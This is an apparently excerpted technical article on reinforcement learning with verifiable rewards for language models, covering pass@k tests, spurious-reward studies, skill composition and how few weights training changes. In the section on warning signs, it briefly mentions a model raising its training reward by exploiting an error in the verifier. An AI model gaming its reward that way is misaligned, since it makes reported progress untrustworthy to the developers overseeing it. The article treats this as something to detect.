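A pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. At a success rate p, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 0.72 at 20% and 0.08 at 1%. The one-bit limit applies even when the model writes 10,000 tokens, while supervised fine-tuning on an example of that length provides a target at every token.

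Over R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, the accuracy reward supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or one bit for about every 126,000 weights. This doesn't limit how far the weights can move, because each update also depends on the text of the attempts. But the model wrote that text itself, so the accuracy reward was the only source of new information about the tasks apart from the prompts and the format reward.

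Reinforcement learning therefore plausibly selects mostly among methods that pretraining already made available, but the arithmetic doesn't prove this. The 0.67 megabytes is about the size of a novel in plain text, which is enough to describe many new methods. A reward with more possible values, such as the fraction of tests passed, can also carry more than one bit.

### Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones

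A GRPO update makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. To see what each effect contributes, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on only the correct rollouts or only the wrong ones. They used 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset and sampled 8 rollouts per problem.

They measured the results with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also depends on how varied the answers are. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the scores in per cent were:

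| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

The model that never received a reward for a right answer improved almost as much in ordinary accuracy as the GRPO model, and it kept the starting model's pass@256 on MATH. Training on right answers alone raised accuracy but lowered pass@256 by nearly six points. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are much weaker evidence, because that test has only 30 problems and the gap between 50.0% and 53.3% is a single problem.

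A small example shows why the two halves have different effects. Suppose a model partway through a solution can continue with A (wrong, probability 0.6), B (right, probability 0.3) or C (also right, probability 0.1). Rewarding a sample of B with one step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09. C becomes less likely even though it is correct, because raising B's probability lowers all the others. Penalising a sample of A instead gives 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, so both correct continuations become more likely.

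Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. In this example it starts at 0.90, falls slightly to 0.89 after the reward and rises to 0.98 after the penalty. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern on a larger scale. Entropy dropped quickly when they trained on right answers only, stayed close to the starting model's level when they trained on wrong answers only, and declined gradually with GRPO.

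Penalties don't always preserve variety. If the model samples an unlikely wrong continuation and is penalized for it, most of the probability it loses goes to the most likely continuation, right or wrong. In the example, B goes from 3 times as likely as C to 3.7 times after the penalty on A, though it reaches 6.7 times after the reward for B.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that negative reinforcement refines what a model already knows and doesn't introduce new behaviour. A penalty redistributes probability according to the model's existing preferences, and this redistribution stops once the model stops making mistakes. Their results for Qwen3-4B fit this account. The model already had the skill before this training, since it scores 94.5% on MATH with its thinking mode on. The team trained it with that mode off. Training on wrong answers alone brought it to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%, while training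 on right answers alone brought no improvement.

The team also tried keeping both the rewards for right answers and the penalties for wrong ones, but giving the rewards a tenth of their usual weight. This matched the best accuracy on MATH, 76.6%, with a pass@256 of 96.7%. The team recommends the method for models that are already strong in the subject, as both of its Qwen models were in mathematics. The method is not standard practice, and *GrowMTP* did the reverse by halving the weight of negative advantages.

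### How large these runs are

Descriptions of this training often refer to "billions of steps." That fits the number of tokens the model generates, but runs have far fewer weight updates.

| | R1-Zero | Small robot-control run |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per update | 512 | 64 |
| Weight updates | 10,400 | 60 |
| Rollouts in total | 5.3 million | 3,840 |
| Most tokens the limits allowed | 211 billion | 157 million |

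Each R1-Zero update used a batch of 16 answers to each of 32 questions. DeepSeek's description of the run doesn't include the total number of tokens generated, but the limit per answer was 32,768 tokens until update 8,200 and 65,536 after that, which gives the upper bound in the table. The total was about 5 billion if answers averaged 1,000 tokens, and about 27 billion if they averaged 5,000. When DeepSeek doubled the limit, answer lengths and scores both jumped.

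Recent runs are also short when counted in updates. Nemotron 3 Super's took an estimated 290 steps, and *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes runs of 300 to 400 updates. The second run in the table, from *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, trained a model with 4 billion weights to control a robot by writing code, and took about twelve hours on eight graphics processors.

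Small models also write long answers. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), the average rollout at step 200 was about 2,086 tokens for a model with 0.6 billion weights and 1,191 for one with 1.7 billion. At these lengths, a million rollouts contain more than a billion tokens.

R1-Zero is simpler to study than R1, which went through four stages after pretraining. The developers first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought, after which it scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%. A second round of fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples that included many correct answers from the previous stage, brought it to 78.1%, and a final round of reinforcement learning raised it to 79.8%.

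The last round made much more difference outside mathematics. It raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, from 62.1% to 87.6%. Comparing R1 with its base model therefore mixes the effects of imitation, checked rewards and learned preferences.

### Signs that a run is failing

The average training reward is easy to track but not very informative. Yu and colleagues found that it rose steadily in most of their experiments whatever settings they used, and that its final value often had little correlation with accuracy on problems outside the training set. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a model learns the training problems in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones. Reward could also rise without a matching gain in accuracy if the model had learned to exploit an error in the verifier. Developers can tell the two apart by checking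 a sample of the rewarded answers again with a stricter test. If the answers are correct, overfitting is the more likely explanation.

A rapid fall in entropy is another warning sign. In the team's first runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy dropped early and the answers within some groups became nearly identical. Identical answers earn identical rewards, so these groups stopped providing a training signal, and the model no longer produced alternatives that might have worked better. Raising the upper clipping limit fixed this. Very high entropy is also a bad sign and often comes with gibberish and repetition. The team got its best results when entropy rose slowly.

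Answer length is harder to interpret. It often grows as the model learns to reason for longer, but it can also grow because the model is repeating itself, and it can stall or shrink for long periods even when training is going well. Yu and colleagues therefore check it alongside accuracy on held-out problems.

Stable entropy doesn't guarantee further progress. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) ran GRPO on programming tasks with 8, 12 and 16 rollouts per task, and neither entropy nor answer length collapsed in any run. With 12 rollouts, accuracy on a separate programming benchmark peaked at 16.1% at step 70 and finished at 15.3%. The drop is small enough to be noise, but a developer can check only by testing the model throughout the run and keeping earlier versions. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* tested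 the model every 20 or 25 steps but saved it only every 100, so a peak around step 70 would have shown up in the scores, but there would have been no saved model from that point.

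## Testing whether the trained model can do anything new

If a model solves 10% of a set of problems before training and 40% afterwards, it may have learned new methods or may be using old ones more reliably. Researchers can't tell which from one attempt per problem, so they give the starting model many attempts at each. If the starting model eventually solves the problems that the trained model solves, training has probably made an existing ability more reliable.

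The test needs a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution, as would a program that picked tokens at random. "New" can only mean that the starting model almost never finds a solution within a realistic number of attempts.

### Pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a pass@64 of 73% and a pass@256 of 99.4%.

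In practice p is unknown. Researchers sample n attempts, count the correct ones (c), and calculate the chance that a random selection of k of those attempts includes at least one correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose them while missing every correct one. If 3 of 64 attempts are correct and k is 16, the share of selections that miss all three is

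C(61, 16) / C(64, 16) = (48 × 47 × 46) / (64 × 63 × 62) = 0.415,

so pass@16 is about 0.585. Using 3/64 as p in the simpler formula gives 0.536, and that shortcut is too low on average. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

If none of the 64 attempts is correct, the estimate is zero for every k. But a model with a true success rate of 4.6% would still fail all 64 attempts about one time in twenty, so a model with an estimate of zero may still be able to solve the problem occasionally.

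Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. Suppose a starting model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 40%. But the starting model has the higher average pass@k from 14 attempts onward, and at 256 attempts it averages 99.7%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

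### Starting models overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after RLVR, on six benchmarks and with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were ahead at one attempt, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which has many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

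The team also ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The scores in per cent were:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

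Some of the late decline may come from the small training set. Each step used 128 problems, with 8 attempts at each, so by step 450 the model had gone through all 2,000 training problems about 29 times. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on those problems but only 3 points on new ones, which suggests overfitting.

The run made about 230 attempts at each problem, which helps explain why so little new appeared. A solution the model finds once in 1,000 attempts had only a one-in-five chance of appearing during the run, unless training on other problems made it more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this limit.

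Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, a starting model with 7 billion weights solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a sample from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained one solved 20, including one the starting model had missed.

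Less varied answers explain only part of the loss. When the team made the trained model's sampling more random, to match the starting model's entropy, it did slightly better but still trailed the starting model at large k. In contrast, a 7-billion-weight model trained by distillation, which means fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, stayed well above its base model throughout the pass@k curve. So the test can detect new abilities when training adds them.

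### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Large k also gives a model more chances to guess. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so a blind guesser would have a 64% chance of guessing the right one within 1,024 attempts. If only one attempt in ten were a blind guess, the chance of guessing correctly would still be about 10%.

Yue and colleagues tried to rule out guessing by removing AIME problems that a model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked similar. The researchers also read the correct responses to the hardest of these problems. The starting model had at least one sound chain of thought for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the trained model for 4 of the 6. This is direct evidence that the starting model could reason its way to some hard answers, but six problems are too few to show how common guessing was overall.

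In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored models with their metric CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model that the DAPO team had trained from it, and used a language model with 8 billion weights to judge each chain of thought several times.

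On ordinary pass@k, they found, as Yue and colleagues had, that the starting model caught up with the trained one as k grew. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The two teams differ over whether a right answer with bad reasoning should count as solving the problem, and it shouldn't when the question is what a model can do.

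However, a judge that wrongly rejected sound but untidy reasoning from the starting model would create a false gap. Wen and colleagues checked by hand the cases where a model had a few right answers but no approved reasoning, where such errors would matter most. The gap also varied by benchmark. It was small on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, and absent on Minerva, perhaps because the DAPO training data contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

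Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning that the verifier never checks. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so it has a higher advantage on average and training makes it more common, just as training makes harmful slips rarer. This requires the model to already produce some sound reasoning.

Programming offers a cleaner comparison, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The two teams' findings conflict here. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat its starting model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, even at large k. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, also kept a lead over the same starting model, and that lead came only from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues tested two other trained models on LiveCodeBench and saw the usual crossover. AceReason-Nemotron,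 Skywork-OR1 and one of Yue's models all started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the type of starting model can't fully explain the conflict, and the training recipes may matter.

### Longer training

Yue's run made about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. In 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues published ProRL, a method for much longer runs. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before the model could explore properly. The developers reported new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training, but also some losses in pass@k.

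Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the ProRL models with far more attempts. Four of ProRL's developers were on the team. The starting model had 1.5 billion weights and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. ProRL then used GRPO with several measures to keep the model exploring, including separate clipping limits and periodic resets of the reference model. Wu and colleagues sampled up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 for some puzzles. For the second version of the model, the results were:

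| | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the trained model solved it | 9 | 39 |
| Only the starting model solved it | 62 | 113 |
| Neither solved it | 127 | 666 |

In total, training gained 48 problems and lost 175 in the second version, compared with 36 and 163 in the first. Some of these changes must be luck, since a model may solve a very hard problem in one set of samples and miss it in the next. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance suggests that training did narrow the range of problems the model can solve.

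Guessing makes some of the mathematics results hard to interpret. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and the trained model solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Random guessing would solve nearly all the problems with that many attempts.

ProRL's claim holds in a limited form. Most of the gains came outside mathematics, and the team judged that a few kinds of puzzle, such as colouring graphs with 20 points, showed real expansion. The two papers' main findings are compatible, because a model can learn to solve some kinds of problem while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others. The larger models in the study changed less. One with 14 billion weights gained 16 problems and lost 23.

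None of these comparisons involved a model larger than 32 billion weights. R1-Zero had 671 billion and trained on far more attempts, so the results may not hold for runs of that size.

### The 29 "newly solved" problems

A more direct test is to take the problems that a trained model has apparently learned to solve and check whether the untrained model could already solve them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about internal features, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. It found 29 problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once.

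| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's pass@k | 0.235 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The result is less striking than it sounds, because the team counted a problem as unsolved if the untrained model failed it once while always choosing the most likely next token. When sampled normally, that model solved these problems nearly a quarter of the time, so they were not far beyond its ability. The test doesn't cover problems that the untrained model fails hundreds of times. The sample is also small. If 10% of all newly solved problems were beyond the untrained model, a random sample of 29 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

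The experiment does show how misleading a before-and-after comparison with one attempt per problem can be. Answer format can also distort these comparisons. In a separate run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to be in the required wrapper, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when any format counted, so most of the gain came from formatting. After a further 2,000 steps, the more lenient score reached 40.8%, against 30.0% for the untrained model, so longer training seems to have improved the model's mathematics too. The percentages fit a test of about 120 problems, so the difference would be about 13 problems.

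A few worked examples in the prompt can also bring out abilities that a starting model doesn't show by default. In the same study, adding examples raised a starting model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost level with the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. Comparing a trained model with a starting model that was given no examples may therefore overstate what training added. Yue and colleagues gave their starting models no examples, but those models still beat the trained ones at large k, which makes that result stronger.

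### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If training teaches a model something about the tasks, replacing the reward with noise should remove the gain. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. They ran GRPO on the same problems with five different rewards:

| What earned the reward | Change on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
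| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A common but wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that training with correct rewards did. A large benchmark gain is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from being told which answers were right.

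Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and predicted the program's output itself, because it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to at least 90%.

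To test whether using code contributed to the improvement, the team made the model begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. Accuracy rose to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Llama models didn't use code on these problems by default, and a fine-tuned version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, almost always used it but did worse with it. In the team's experiments, random and wrong rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, while correct rewards did help OLMo. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to use code, which improved its answers, and training could easily make it do so more often.

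A random reward can make a habit more common because of GRPO's clipping. Random advantages raise each token's probability as often as they lower it. But for a token with probability 0.9, clipping limits only the decreases, stopping them at 0.72. Repeated updates on the same batch can therefore favour whatever the model was already likely to write. In runs without clipping, the reliable improvement disappeared, though individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

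This explanation is disputed. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which researchers calculated that the clipping bias is too small to matter, and reported gains from random rewards on other model families too. Alternatively, the model may have memorised the benchmark. In a test Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

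*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training with random rewards and with rewards for wrong answers only. According to Gupta and Joshi, only rewards for correct answers gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that DeepScaleR, the training set it shares with *Spurious Rewards*, doesn't overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. But even when the training problems are clean, a model can recall the answers to a contaminated test.

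The same concern affects pass@k. A starting model that has memorised a solution may recall it once in a few hundred attempts, which looks like an existing ability to solve the problem. The 2025 AIME results are therefore especially useful for models such as Qwen2.5, whose training data ended before the exam. Wen and colleagues found their widest gap on that exam. Shao and colleagues also found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on it, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With correct rewards, unlike with the other rewards, code reasoning first increased and then declined as the model got better at solving problems in words.

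Memorised answers and a tendency to write Python can't explain every gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an early version of OLMo 2 on a mathematics instruction followed by random tokens instead of a question, with rewards decided by coin toss. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. It can't have learned any mathematics during this training, because there was no problem to solve. The instruction specified how to present the answer, so practice with that format may account for some of the gain. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The OLMo and Llama gains conflict with the finding that random rewards seldom help outside the Qwen family, but the study behind that finding used different prompts and a different version of OLMo.

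### Combining known skills

Researchers cannot easily show that a skill is new when nobody knows everything in a model's pretraining data. Some therefore build artificial tasks, teach a model the separate skills, and test whether reinforcement learning can train it to combine them.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used invented biographies to study two skills, recalling facts from the weights and using facts given in the prompt. Reinforcement learning produced a strategy that combined the two, but only if supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model each skill separately.

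Yuan, Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with artificial functions in a paper for a 2026 conference. Their model could already apply each function separately, and it learned to apply one to the result of another. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a stricter condition. Its tasks chained together several calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. If the fine-tuning data included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. If the data included none, performance did not improve, even though the model could do each calculation. This conflicts with Yuan's result, because both studies rewarded models for solving combined tasks. One possible reason is that a model with no experience of chaining succeeded too rarely to receive a useful signal.

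*OMEGA* (2025) often reports more pessimistic results, but its models practised two mathematical skills separately, with no training problem that needed both. They often scored above 69% on each skill, yet mostly failed when a problem required both. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. These models never received a reward for combining skills, so their failure doesn't contradict studies in which the reward depended on doing so.

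Models can also apply a learned combination of skills to larger problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After training, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and used tree shapes they hadn't seen. They learned shallow, balanced trees first, and some lopsided ones remained difficult throughout training.

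*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary mathematics problems by joining two into one. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems. Accuracy was 69.4% against 40.3% for a model with 4 billion weights, and 78.4% against 58.5% for one with 30 billion. These are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the starting models could have solved the chains given a few hundred attempts.

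Training can also produce a new ability by making old skills more reliable. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the starting model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts would give it about a 1% chance of success. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 59% of the time. This counts as a new ability under the pass@k test, although the starting model could already do every step sometimes. To tell whether training added new skills or made old ones more reliable, a developer has to sample the starting model on the separate steps as well as on the whole problem.

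## Measuring how much of the model changed

A developer who has both the starting model and the trained one can also compare them directly, without a benchmark. Subtracting the starting weights from the trained weights gives the change in each weight. Running both models on the same text shows how much their next-token probabilities differ. Both comparisons show much smaller differences than the jump in test scores would suggest.

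### Most stored weights stay the same

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models from before and after reinforcement learning and counted the weights that differed. Across 7 training algorithms and 10 models, roughly 5 to 30% of the weights had changed, compared with 85 to 94% for supervised fine-tuning. Several of the algorithms use no verifier and learn from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but the result was similar for R1-Zero, which was rewarded for correct answers and had 14% of its weights change.

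Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The exception was the normalization layers, which rescale activations and hardly changed. The change to a typical matrix had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so no small set of independent directions could reproduce it exactly.

The team then repeated two of the runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. One repeat scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the original run, and 90.5% of the two models' weights matched. So the other weights didn't need to change, but the team could identify which weights those were only by completing the full run first.

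### Rounding hides many of the changes

Much of this sparsity comes from how computers store weights. Most developers use bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so if an update changes such a weight by 0.000001, the result rounds back to the old value.

The change isn't lost, because training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in a more precise 32-bit format and adds each update to that copy. The bf16 weight moves only when the precise copy has gone more than halfway to the next bf16 number. Halfway is 0.00006, so this takes about 60 changes of 0.000001 in the same direction. The gaps grow with the size of the weight:

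| Weight near | Gap to the next bf16 number | Changes of 0.000001 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 61 |
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | about 490 |
| 1.5 | 0.0078 | about 3,900 |

This may be why the normalization layers seemed not to change, since developers usually initialize their weights at 1.

A change of 0.000001 is realistic. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different Zhu from the one behind the experiments on negative reinforcement) used a learning rate of 0.000001, and their optimizer moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update. One of their runs had 1,200 updates. If every update moved a weight near 0.02 in the same direction, the weight would end up about ten bf16 numbers away. If each update moved it up or down at random, it would typically travel √1,200 × 0.000001, or about 0.000035, which is too little to change its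 stored value. In this simplified picture, only about 8% of such randomly moved weights would end up with a different stored value.

With a learning rate ten times higher, the typical distance would be 0.00035, and about 86% of those weights would visibly change. Zhu and colleagues tested this and report that most of the sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate, but they give no figures. They also cite *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which found that the sparsity mostly disappears when the weights are stored in 32 bits. Most of the "unchanged" weights had therefore probably received updates too small or too inconsistent to register.

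The earlier count had another problem. It treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 numbers are closer together than that, so the count missed some real changes. A weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance that scales with the weight, which amounts to asking whether the stored bits are identical. Some of their results were:

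| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO, mathematics | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO, mathematics | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, second version | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO, mathematics | 91.7% |

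Across the models compared, about 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6 to 19% after SFT. With the correction, RLVR still changed a smaller share of weights than SFT, but the figure of "5 to 30% changed" was too low for some models. In ProRL, the longest run, nearly two thirds of the weights changed.

The share of changed weights also depends on the learning rate and the length of the run, so it helps to measure the average size of the change too. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on two Qwen models, using the same amount of data and number of steps, though they don't say whether the learning rates matched. Converted to a share of the average weight, their figures give a change of about 0.3% after reinforcement learning for both models. After SFT, it was about 0.7% for the larger model and 1.9%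 for the smaller one. A stored bf16 weight changes only if the update is at least 0.2 to 0.4% of its size, so when the average change is about 0.3%, whether a weight appears changed can depend on rounding.

### Training on its own answers keeps a model close to where it started

RLVR might change less of the model than SFT because it uses rewards, or because the model learns from text it wrote itself. To separate these explanations, Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers, and 91% of the weights stayed the same. In models trained by a preference method on unfamiliar text, only about 7% stayed the same. The source of the text therefore made far more difference than the type of training. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run had little effect, with 68.8% of weights unchanged compared to 69.8%.

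*RL's Razor* offers an explanation, which Zhu and colleagues build on. Many different models could solve a given task, and training a model on its own samples tends to lead to one close to the starting model. Here, "close" means that the KL divergence is low. To compute it, take the log of the ratio of the new model's probability to the starting model's for each answer, and average over the answers the new model gives.

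The model in the earlier example can continue a solution with A (wrong, probability 0.6), B (right, 0.3) or C (right, 0.1). If training removes A and keeps B and C in proportion, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.4) = 0.92. This is the smallest divergence possible for a model that is always right. Always choosing B would give 1.20, and always choosing C would give 2.30. If a human teacher prefers another correct continuation, to which the original model gives a probability of 0.001, imitating the teacher perfectly would give a divergence of 6.9.

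Real training doesn't reach exactly the closest solution. GRPO pushes the model toward always choosing B, because B comes up more often than C. But 1.20 is still much closer than 6.9, and the model can't move toward an answer it never samples.

Shenfeld and colleagues use this closeness to explain why models trained on their own answers lose fewer of their earlier abilities than models trained on answers from other sources. They still lose some, as NVIDIA found when it trained on one environment at a time.

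### Where the changes land

Runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights, though the overlap is only partial. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and different algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that both runs had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In one layer, the result was between 0.55 and 0.60 for every type of matrix. If the runs had changed the same number of weights at random, it would have been between 0.37 and 0.47. The random figure is high because each run changed around 60% of the weights.

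The team explains the pattern with what it calls a three-gate theory:

- Each update can change the model's predictions only a little, because the model learns from its own samples and because of clipping or a KL penalty. A small change in predictions allows only a small change in the weights.
- The pretrained weights determine where that change goes. A weight matrix is equivalent to a list of simple operations, each of which detects one pattern in the activations and writes out another. A few of these, called the principal directions, are much stronger than the rest. Altering them would disrupt the model's output, so the updates mostly go elsewhere.
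- Storage in bf16 then hides the smallest changes, which makes a widespread but uneven change look sparse.

The theory shows mathematically that a small update can't rotate or rescale the principal directions much, but this holds for any small update, including one from SFT. The claim that RLVR avoids those directions rests on experiments, so the mathematics is weaker than "provably" in the paper's subtitle suggests.

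Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B before and after RLVR and SFT. RLVR left the strongest operations in each matrix nearly unchanged, while SFT rotated them and changed their strengths. Models trained to search the web or carry out other multi-step tasks showed the same pattern. This measurement doesn't depend on bf16 in the way a count of changed weights does.

The team also froze different parts of a small model and trained the rest. After 320 steps, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was:

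| Weights that could change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 57.4% |
| The half most important to the principal directions | 53.8% |
| The other half | 55.4% |
| A selected 74% (small or non-principal weights) | 56.2% |
| A random 74% | 55.3% |

The order fits the theory, but the differences are small, and training only the principal half still came within four points of training everything.

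Another experiment showed that the overlap depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged. The team rotated the internal numbers in two layers of a model and adjusted the weights that take them as input, so that the model computed exactly what it had before. When they trained this model, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to the random level in the altered layers and stayed high in the others.

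This doesn't settle why the runs overlap. In any run, a small weight's rounded value changes after a few updates in the same direction, so rounding alone would create some overlap. Rotating a matrix mixes its weights and changes which ones are small, so it would destroy this kind of overlap too. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only amplifies a real tendency to change certain weights, and the bands of changed rows and columns they found in the matrices support this. Repeating the overlap measurement on 32-bit copies of the weights would be a more direct test.

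### Very small updates can be enough

A developer can also ask how much of a model needs to change by limiting the change in advance. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA.

The rank is the number of columns in B. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it has only 8,192. The adapter can detect one pattern in the activations and add one pattern in response.

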